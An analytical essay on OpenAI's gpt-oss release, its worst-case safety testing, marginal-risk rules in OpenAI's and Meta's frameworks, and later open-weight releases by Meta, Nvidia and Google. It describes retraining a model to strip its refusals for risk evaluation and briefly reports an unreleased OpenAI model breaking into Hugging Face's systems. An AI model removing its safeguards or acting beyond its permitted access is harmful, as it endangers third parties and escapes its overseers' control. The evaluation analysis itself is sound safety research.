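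He was talking about Chinese models in general. NDTV names DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as examples. K2 came out in July, more than three months after OpenAI announced its plan, so it could have affected only the last few weeks of work.

Altman's January remark is better evidence than his August one. He made it before OpenAI had an open model to promote, and he admitted a mistake and a disagreement inside the company, neither of which obviously helped OpenAI. By August he had a model to promote, and a warning about Chinese influence was likely to be popular in Washington. Even so, the August remark was a concession, because OpenAI had presented gpt-oss at the release's press briefing as a proactive effort to give users what they wanted. Goldman judged that gpt-oss was clearly also a strategic response to growing open-source competition.

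OpenAI has also given different reasons to different audiences. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026), it described the purpose of its open models as "to democratize access to powerful AI and support broad innovation". Internal messages from February and March 2025 would be better evidence than any of these statements. The lawsuit made the 2022 email public, and comparable messages from those two months could show whether OpenAI discussed DeepSeek or the customers first.

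### The other causes

OpenAI's alternative explanation is customer demand. When the company announced the plan, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said startups and developers had told OpenAI that they needed to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, control response speed, run models on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). Industry insiders told Fortune much the same in April and cautioned against treating DeepSeek as the whole explanation.

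The models fit Lightcap's account well. They are small enough to run on a single server or a laptop. Before the release, OpenAI worked with AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake on running the models in-house and fine-tuning them. According to its help pages, OpenAI doesn't offer gpt-oss in ChatGPT or through its API, so people have to run the models on their own machines or another company's. If OpenAI had only wanted to look open, it could have published something less practical.

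But customer demand and R1 are related causes. Before January 2025, a company that wanted to run a strong reasoning model on its own servers had very little to choose from, because o1 was closed. R1 gave such companies a good model for free, and it gave OpenAI a competitor for a kind of customer it had never served. Some of the startups that Lightcap mentions may have been asking for what DeepSeek had just shown them. Demand seems to me to explain what OpenAI built better than it explains when OpenAI decided to build it.

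Meta and Alibaba had been publishing strong open-weight models since 2023, so OpenAI had already faced pressure from them without releasing an open-weight language model. Alibaba's Qwen3 came out on 28 April 2025, after OpenAI had announced that it would release one, so it can't have prompted the decision, though it may have raised the standard that gpt-oss had to meet.

Meta's weakness in open models may have influenced OpenAI more than its strength. Llama 4 disappointed many developers that April, and Llama's use on OpenRouter had collapsed by August. Altman's claim that the world would otherwise have built on Chinese models makes sense only if he didn't expect Meta to provide an American alternative. If Llama had stayed popular, OpenAI would have had less reason to release an open-weight model.

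The White House endorsed open models late, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. That was less than two weeks before gpt-oss came out and almost four months after OpenAI had committed to releasing an open model. But President Trump had called DeepSeek a wake-up call in January, so OpenAI could already guess that the government would welcome an American open model.

The political climate is visible mainly in how OpenAI presented the release. Altman said he was glad the world could build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values", which heise took as a reference to China. In a policy post summarised by brainai-pro's *Open Weights and AI for All* (2025), OpenAI also recommended open weights to governments that need to keep sensitive data within their borders.

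Without R1, OpenAI would probably still have released an open-weight language model at some point, since Altman had wanted to in 2022 and customers were asking for one. It would more likely have been an older model and would probably have come later. This is a judgement from the sequence of events, and it depends a good deal on whether Weil's remark about older models accurately described the plan in January. It may not have, since he was answering off the cuff on Reddit.

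### How researchers received the models

Nathan Lambert, who had been campaigning for American open models and had launched the ATOM Project the day before, titled his response "OpenAI validates the open ecosystem (finally)". Willison, who runs many open models on his laptop, called the new ones "really good" in the title of his review. Nicholas Gordon (2025), in *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, suggested that the release might be more consequential than GPT-5.

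The main complaint was that OpenAI had opened too little. Experts told Goldman that the models were hardly "open", given what the company had withheld, but Gordic thought OpenAI had done the best it could while protecting its core business.

Developers adopted the models quickly, as Lambert and Brand's download scores showed, and kept using them. In April 2026, OpenAI's Hugging Face page listed about 8.1 million recent downloads for the smaller model and 3.4 million for the larger. Both were eight months old by then, which is old for an open model.

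Although gpt-oss was popular with developers, it didn't produce the outcome Altman had described. Developers kept basing more and more of their new models on Chinese ones. One American model family wasn't enough to reverse that, particularly as OpenAI didn't follow it with another.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has continued to publish weights, but only for specialised models. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the two gpt-oss models fine-tuned to check text against a developer's own safety policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as a research preview, under the same Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI also released a small experimental model, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, to accompany a paper on how language models work internally.

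OpenAI released Privacy Filter, another open-weight model, on 22 April 2026. It finds and masks personal information such as names in text, and with 1.5 billion parameters it is small enough to run in a web browser. devtake's *OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a 1.5B PII redactor* calls it OpenAI's first open-weight model since GPT-2, but OpenAI had already released gpt-oss.

None of these replaces gpt-oss as a general-purpose model. In the forum thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, one user asked for a successor with 48 billion parameters, trained on the output of GPT-5.5. OpenAI also hasn't released the weights of the retired models that Weil mentioned in January 2025.

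OpenAI has meanwhile released several new generations of closed models. The product releases it listed between July and early November 2026 include GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, and the company describes none of them as open-weight. Because the list covers only product releases, it could omit a small research model, but it is unlikely to omit a new gpt-oss. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 through ChatGPT and its API on 17 November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*.

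The delay between OpenAI's closed and open models has grown. When gpt-oss-120b came out, it roughly matched a small closed model that was less than four months old. By November 2026 it was still OpenAI's best general-purpose open model, and the closed model it matched was nineteen months old. If OpenAI were in a race to release open models, the delay should have shrunk as Chinese releases got stronger.

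The large shift of gateway customers to Chinese open models also came in 2026. If losing customers were enough to make OpenAI release open-weight models, it had far more reason to do so then than in 2025, but it responded with cheaper closed models instead. In September it released GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the price of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and in November it priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra.

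Some people at OpenAI also had doubts about open weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as head of strategic futures, posted a response. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Ball thought the open approach risked making AI "ungovernable" and was surprised that China still allowed it for models this good. Ball was writing in his own name and added that he might accept the marginal risk of a model like K3, so his post is weak evidence of company policy. But it suggests that the disagreement Altman mentioned on Reddit had continued.

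## How was gpt-oss tested, and can a rival's release lower the bar?

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. It wanted to know how dangerous the model could become once an attacker had retrained it, and how much that would matter when anyone could already download strong models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The difference a model's release makes depends on what rivals have already released, even though the model's own capabilities don't.

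### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, the basis of NTIA's 2024 advice, is the risk that a release adds. The industry's own wording, in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), is that a model with heightened marginal risk is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". As a subtraction:

*marginal risk = risk with the model published − risk without it*

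The risk without the model includes whatever people can do with rival models. If a model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability and the best model already online scores 35, publishing it adds 15 points. If, the week before, a rival releases a model that scores 48, publishing adds only 2. The developer then has much less reason to hold its model back, even though the model hasn't changed.

Absolute risk is what a model lets people do compared with a fixed reference point, such as the tools of a particular year. If a developer considers marginal risk in addition to an absolute limit, it might keep a model under the limit private because the model is far ahead of everything published. A developer that uses marginal risk instead of an absolute limit may release a model over the limit because a rival's is just as dangerous. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used marginal risk in addition to an absolute limit.

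### What OpenAI set out to measure

Developers of earlier open-weight models had often judged a model's danger by how often it refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that this measures only the released version, and that an attacker can train the refusals away. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% because it always refused. After retraining, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

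OpenAI therefore used worst-case fine-tuning, in which a developer retrains its own model to increase its harmful abilities before release, to see what an attacker could achieve. The team assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model of this quality from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they removed the model's refusals without reducing its general ability, then raised its ability in biology and cybersecurity as far as they could. They did this only with the larger gpt-oss model and did not publish the retrained versions.

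The team was testing for a level of ability called High. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, defines it separately for each area. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. In cybersecurity, it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws. OpenAI also tracks a third area, AI that speeds up AI research, but the team did not retrain gpt-oss for it because they judged the model far from High and unlikely to gain much.

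OpenAI has to put strong safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. Its main safeguards against malicious users are refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring of use, and limiting access to people it trusts. None of these would hold for a model that strangers run on their own machines, so a High result would in practice probably have stopped the release. A closed product can be released with a High rating, as OpenAI had done less than three weeks before gpt-oss with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology.

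### What the tests found

In biology, the retrained model did well on questions that mainly require knowledge and badly on finding errors in laboratory work.

| Biology test | Experts' mark | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on creating a biological threat | about 20% | above |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on and obscure knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answers); 63% (80th-percentile expert) | between the two |
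| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | below |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% | below |

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study. PhD scientists wrote down procedures that they had used in the lab and that could not be found online, then introduced mistakes. Twelve experts took the test, and their 80th-percentile score became the score to beat.

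OpenAI also compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss one point better than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and worse on all the other biology tests in their own set. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), o3 leads on the multiple-choice questions too. The model card covers the released version and the paper covers a nearly finished one, so a one-point difference means little. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and on average the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3.

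The cybersecurity results were weaker, with the retrained model scoring three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles. OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, and no model completed any of them without help. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but they would expose an attacker working on a live system.

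Extra training on hacking improved gpt-oss's results very little. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and the model already had extensive training in working through long tasks. Biology results improved more because the released model had been refusing some questions and the retrained one used a web browser better.

OpenAI had also tried a safeguard that stays with the weights. Before training gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous biological text and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins", but they thought an attacker might not gain much quickly by training the model on biology again.

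OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after the retraining.

### Who checked the work

Outside review mattered because OpenAI was testing its own model before a launch it had already announced. OpenAI asked METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent.

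METR (2025) gives the most informative account of what the review could and couldn't do. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. The early results OpenAI shared came from a retrained o4-mini, not from gpt-oss. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

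The review improved the tests. METR asked for more robust checks on ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI fixed the errors and reran the models. It also trained the model on material closer to that test. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It says OpenAI counted nine of those 17 as adopted, but the figures in METR's own table add up to eight.

METR could not get a clear statement from OpenAI of what would have counted as High. This mattered to METR because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so a model's rating could depend on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find mistakes in lab procedures. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it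 had chosen them or how it had registered them.

In my view, the main weakness in the finding is that outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that o3 was below the risk threshold. They can see that gpt-oss was about as capable as o3 or somewhat less so, but if OpenAI misjudged o3, it probably misjudged gpt-oss too.

OpenAI's tests may also have underestimated what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and their tests mostly measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions left out better-funded organisations, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the result. In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because methods for getting more out of a model keep improving.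 If later tests of gpt-oss gave a worse result, OpenAI couldn't recall the weights.

### What the Chinese releases changed

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. In SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a web browser.

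Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2 while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and OpenAI added both to its comparison. It concluded that both were so advanced that gpt-oss would not significantly move the frontier for open models. However, gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead over all three Chinese models on TroubleshootingBench, and Wallace and colleagues accept that it may add a small amount of new biological capability.

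Releases from two Chinese companies had therefore made gpt-oss look safer within weeks. They did not change the finding that it was below High, which rested on o3 and the human experts. Without those releases, OpenAI might well have published anyway, since a lead of three to five points is small, but it would have had a harder time defending its claim that gpt-oss added little.

The comparison may overstate the marginal risk of gpt-oss in one way and understate it in another. OpenAI retrained its own model but not the Chinese ones, and it gave most of them no browser. An attacker could therefore get more out of the Chinese models than their scores suggest, which would make the marginal risk of gpt-oss smaller. But the scores don't measure how easy a model is to run, and gpt-oss needs far less hardware than R1. That hardly matters to an attacker with a budget of millions, but it might matter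 to the novice whom the biology threshold is about, particularly as people often publish versions of open models with the refusals already removed.

### The clause in OpenAI's rules

The gpt-oss tests applied rules that OpenAI had revised on 15 April 2025, and the revision included a section on marginal risk. It covers the case in which another developer releases a system with High capability, or with the more dangerous Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, but only if it:

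- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew immediate criticism, which according to Fortune (2025) focused on the line in the announcement saying OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" after a rival's release. OpenAI listed its conditions for doing so right after that line. One of them, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, is a real constraint because it would let outsiders object.

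The other conditions are easier to meet when the rival's model is open-weight. OpenAI could download the model to confirm its abilities, and almost any safeguard on a closed product is more protective than refusals that users can train away. The remaining condition, on overall risk, is itself a marginal-risk test that OpenAI would apply. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

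Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including High models from other companies. The framework does not require OpenAI to publicly acknowledge this part of the judgement.

OpenAI didn't need the clause for gpt-oss, because a model below High doesn't require High safeguards. OpenAI would also struggle to use it to publish the weights of a High model. Once downloaded, the model would have little more protection than the rival's, so it would fail the last condition unless OpenAI could show that something built into the weights, such as the effects of filtering its training data, added real protection. The clause is better suited to loosening the controls on a closed model.

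### Meta's test of unique enablement

Meta's February 2025 rules gave rivals' models a more direct role. Meta (2025) placed a model at its critical threshold if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a set of scenarios that could lead to catastrophe, such as breaking into a well-protected corporate network from end to end. Meta would stop development if it could not reduce that risk.

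The Center for AI Policy objected in *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* that the word "uniquely" narrowed Meta's thresholds. A model can't uniquely enable an attack that another published model already enables, so Meta's wording, read literally, meant that DeepSeek could take a Meta model out of the critical category by publishing an equally dangerous one.

Meta's rules also barred the release of a model that gave "significant uplift" towards one of the scenarios. That definition doesn't require the model to be unique, but it names no baseline, and uplift over the tools of 2021 is very different from uplift over the latest Qwen. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the rules, described the thresholds more loosely, as depending on how far Meta's models "facilitate" the scenarios.

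OpenAI and Meta both track only "net new" risks, meaning harms that people cannot already cause with existing tools and resources. OpenAI borrowed this rule from Meta, which had left "existing" undefined, then added "e.g., available as of 2021" and excluded frontier AI from the comparison. OpenAI's biology threshold also measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, so a stronger DeepSeek model doesn't change which OpenAI models count as High in biology. A rival can still affect the safeguards that OpenAI requires once a model is classified.

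### The rules in force in late 2026

Meta has since dropped the word. Under the second version of its rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Several models can contribute substantially to the same attack, so a rival's release no longer exempts Meta's model by definition. Rivals' models still inform Meta's decisions, because it compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones, including other companies', and considers information about them when it assesses the remaining risk.

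OpenAI's clause appears to still be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it complies with Californian and European law, and described the Preparedness Framework there as "the foundation" of its approach. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. As of mid-November, it does not seem to have published a new version.

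The changes OpenAI had announced by then made its controls stricter. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company describes a safety review at each stage of a model's development and accepts that its new requirements slow down releases. It had paused some training and held back one closed model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI made these changes after failures of its own, so they don't show how it would respond to a dangerous open-weight model from a rival.

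### Small steps that add up

If every developer asks only how much its model adds to what is already public, each release becomes the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open-weight releases could push the frontier to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements".

In a hypothetical example, two developers score their models on a test of dangerous ability. The highest-scoring published model gets 42, and experts agree that real danger begins at 60. Each developer's rule allows it to publish a model that scores up to four points above the highest-scoring one already available.

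| Release | Developer | Score | Gain over the best published model | Gain over the original 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | B | 50 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | A | 54 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | B | 58 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | A | 62 | 4 | 20 |

All five releases pass. The rule would have stopped A from going from 42 to 62 in a single release, but the two developers together reach 62 without either breaking the rule. One developer with no rule is enough to speed this up. If B published a model that scored 60, A could go straight to 64.

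A four-point step is realistic, since the retrained gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests. Some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error about that large, so a developer could honestly report each step as no clear improvement on what was already available.

The example assumes that each additional point adds the same danger, which is probably wrong. The step from 42 to 46 may give an attacker nothing useful, while the step from 58 to 62 may let a novice succeed. A marginal test that treats the two steps alike is least reliable near the threshold, where reliability matters most.

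The argument for assessing marginal risk is that it measures what a decision changes. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding a new one may protect very few people. This argument works for a release that only matches what is public, but it is weaker for one that goes slightly further, because the added capability is permanent and other developers will build on it.

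### Measuring against a fixed line

A developer can avoid the problem by testing its model's capabilities against a fixed limit. In the example, a limit of 60 allows the first four releases and blocks the fifth, whatever the other developer has published. OpenAI applied this kind of limit to gpt-oss when it tested whether the retrained model reached High. Because of that test, I don't think the gpt-oss release is a case of a rival lowering the bar, even though the Chinese models made OpenAI's supporting argument easier to make.

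However, outsiders can't check whether a fixed limit has changed if the developer keeps it private. METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It recognises that new tests make this difficult, and suggests as a compromise that developers share any changes with the public or outside reviewers before using them.

The choice of tests can also change what counts as High capability. One gpt-oss reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying this would leave a major gap. But ProtocolQA was also the only one of the four earlier biology tests that o3 had not passed. When a model passes it, OpenAI will have to decide whether the model has High capability or the test was too easy, possibly with a launch waiting on the decision.

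Some of OpenAI's thresholds are also more fixed than others. The biology threshold refers to 2021, and the one for AI research compares a model's help with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. The cybersecurity threshold has no date. Under it, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, so if rivals' open models have already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI could argue that its own model does not remove it.

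## Did other American developers become more open?

American developers published more open-weight models after R1, but these came no closer to the developers' best models, and Meta's fell further behind. Google kept its Gemma models about the same size and loosened their licence. Anthropic published no weights. Nvidia released much more than before, though it had begun before DeepSeek became famous.

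### Meta closes its best model

Meta was finishing Llama 4 when R1 came out. When it released the first two Llama 4 models in April 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still described the goal as building the world's leading AI and making it open source, according to NDTV's *Meta Launches Llama 4* (2025). Meta also announced a much larger third model, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters, which it was still training and never released.

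On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He had made a similar reservation in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold back a model if its abilities made publishing it irresponsible. But the letter came a week after the White House endorsed open models and six days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Meta was becoming more cautious about open releases while OpenAI was becoming more open, though both faced the same Chinese competitors.

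Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, but not its weights. It was the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Zuckerberg had set up in mid-2025 under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* calls it the company's first model without open weights. It was available in Meta's own apps and, to a few selected customers, through an API. *Life After Llama*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found it strong on some health and image tests but behind in coding and agentic work, where a model carries out a long task by itself.

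On the day Muse Spark launched, Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta's plan to publish some weights therefore predates the summer, when Chinese models took so much of the gateway traffic.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta kept the promise on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters that can run on a good laptop. It takes up less than 20 GB when compressed to about four bits per weight. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, so the company could publish a useful model without giving away the larger one.

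Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, the same licence as gpt-oss. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) called this an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Meta's licensing became more open, since Llama's terms had restricted very large companies.

In Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card, the company compares it with two open models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma 4:

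| Test | Muse Glimmer 30B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas (using outside software tools) | 75.5 | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (hard software repairs) | 51.2 | 50.2 | 36.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.7 | 60.7 | 43.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 65.9 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 94.7 | 94.1 | 89.2 |
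| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.5 | 84.2 | 85.7 |

Glimmer beats the Qwen model on 12 of the card's 22 capability tests and loses on the other 10. It beats Gemma on 19. These results make it competitive with a good Chinese model of its size, but they are Meta's own figures, and Meta has admitted to boosting Llama 4's published scores with specialised, unreleased versions, according to Fortune (2026).

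According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), Zuckerberg argued in a 6,500-word essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. He presented Meta's openness as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model on the market.

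Meta's risk assessment for Glimmer is short. Meta's rules for severe risks didn't formally apply, because Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark and so doesn't count as "Frontier AI" under them. Meta still rated its risk "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It directly tested only the chemical and biological risk, and inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark's.

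Meta compared Glimmer with rivals' open models in its chemical and biological tests. Glimmer scored about as well as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, and lower than Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 on all six tests. On troubleshooting virology experiments, Glimmer scored 37.0% and Kimi K3 48.0%. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats". Kimi K3, a Chinese model released the month before, is part of this marginal-risk argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it because Google's Gemma 4 was also about as capable as Glimmer. Meta's own tests of the obstacles that stop real attackers gave the same rating. The card doesn't mention worst-case fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did on gpt-oss.

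### Muse Spark Open

Meta had promised the stronger model within "the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), but took more than nine weeks to release it, as Muse Spark Open, on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for any one token. It is somewhat larger than R1 and too big for an ordinary computer, but Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it fits across two of Apple's most powerful desktop machines, with 512 GB of memory each.

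The text of Meta's announcement doesn't include a version number, but the image at the top is named "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights", so Muse Spark Open is almost certainly the model that Zuckerberg promised in August, with extra safety training.

The licence is less generous than Glimmer's. Meta used its own Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. This implies that some can't. Meta had started selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 through its API a few months earlier, so by October it had some sales to protect.

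Meta says it built Muse Spark Open for coding and agentic work, and claims only that it is the most capable American open-weight model. The Indian Express noted in an editorial that three Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8, scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Three days earlier, Meta had launched a more advanced closed model, Muse Wonder. Wang said Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", for both safety and capability reasons (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). He also said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. He expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open (TechCentral.ie, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

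Constantin calls Wang's policy close to the opposite of a remark Zuckerberg made five weeks earlier, that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. This probably overstates the difference. Zuckerberg seems to have been complaining about models that nobody outside a company can use, while Wang's policy concerns only the weights, and Meta did release Muse Wonder to the public.

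The published safety evidence is limited for such a large step. Meta says Muse Spark Open met its own thresholds for release, and it put detailed results in the model card. But it released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised for later. OpenAI, by contrast, published its worst-case study of gpt-oss at the same time as the model.

The case for a thorough report was also stronger than for Glimmer. Meta applied Muse Spark's "moderate or lower" ratings to Glimmer for cyberattacks and loss of control but not for chemistry and biology, which suggests that the original Muse Spark had a higher rating there. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 28 April, judged the remaining risk acceptable "for release in Meta AI", the company's own app, partly because of safeguards around the model. Downloaded weights come without those safeguards, and in the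 same announcement Meta encourages fine-tuning, which users could use to try to remove the extra safety training.

### Why Meta turned back

When Llama's use among developers collapsed, Meta first responded with a closed model, so that loss can't fully explain the open models that followed.

Meta also had little to lose by publishing in 2026. Muse Spark was weak in coding and agentic work, which earn the most for companies selling API access, and Meta had only just begun selling it. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Meta can pay for its models with advertising, unlike developers that depend on subscriptions and API fees. In the earlier inequality, *S* was small for Meta whatever its rivals did. Publishing also gave Zuckerberg a way to attack OpenAI and Anthropic.

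Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives a commercial explanation: Meta had "read the room" as the cost of running AI rose and businesses wanted control of their models. This fits the dates better than R1, because the shift in business use came in the first half of 2026. Nolan adds that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness might help it regain momentum. Zuckerberg's appeal to competition with China is consistent with these explanations, but it was also the argument most likely to win support in Washington.

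European law is a weaker explanation. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act lets developers of free and open models give regulators less documentation, and Constantin notes that this exemption rewards the split Meta has made between open and closed models. But the exemption excludes models that pose systemic risk and requires a genuinely free licence. Glimmer probably qualifies, but Muse Spark Open probably doesn't because of its size and commercial restrictions.

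### Nvidia

Nvidia already had a reason to publish models before R1, because it sells chips. In June 2024 it published Nemotron-4 340B, a large model for producing training data. On 6 January 2025, two weeks before R1, it announced Llama Nemotron, a family of models it was building from Meta's weights.

Nvidia released its Llama Nemotron reasoning models in March and April 2025, having trained them partly on text generated by R1, as R1's licence allowed. R1 changed what went into those models more than it changed the decision to publish them. An American company had used a Chinese model to improve its own open models, which then became another free alternative to R1. Nvidia could have done this without fearing DeepSeek.

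Nvidia then expanded its effort. In December 2025 it announced Nemotron 3, a family of models in three sizes that it had trained from scratch, and published the smallest, with about 30 billion parameters. It published the 120-billion-parameter model in March 2026 and planned a third with about 500 billion. Nemotron is closer to open-source than the open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, because Nvidia also publishes much of its training data and many of its training methods, and those companies do not.

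Nvidia also has a commercial reason to favour open models, because thousands of companies running them would be a safer market. Some of its largest customers, including Google and Amazon, design their own chips. If a few closed developers served everyone from their own data centres, Nvidia would depend on a handful of buyers who were trying to rely on it less. But it had the same incentive in 2024, before R1, so its behaviour is poor evidence that DeepSeek set off a race.

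### Google

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, seven weeks after R1, in sizes up to 27 billion parameters. That is too little time to train such a model from scratch, and Gemma 2 had the same maximum size in June 2024. The largest version of Gemma 4, released in April 2026, has 31 billion parameters.

Google released earlier versions of Gemma under its own terms, which included a list of prohibited uses, but switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. By then Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss all had similarly permissive licences, so a developer choosing between models of equal quality had a reason to avoid one with Google's old terms. Competition for developers is the most likely explanation for the switch, though Google's lawyers may simply have come to see the old terms as pointless.

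Test scores suggest that Google's open-weight Gemma models trail its closed models by about a year. Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, scores 66.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, according to Meta's model card. Google reported 63.8% and 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it launched that model in March 2025. The test conditions differed, and a small model can do well on these tests without matching a larger one in everyday use.

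Google's record fits poorly with the idea that losing customers pushes companies to publish their models' weights. Google lost much of its gateway traffic to DeepSeek in July 2026, but a month later the Gemma model that Meta chose as a rival for Glimmer was still the one from April. Google can instead offer cheap versions of Gemini and run them on chips it makes itself, so it can cut prices further than most companies before publishing becomes the better choice.

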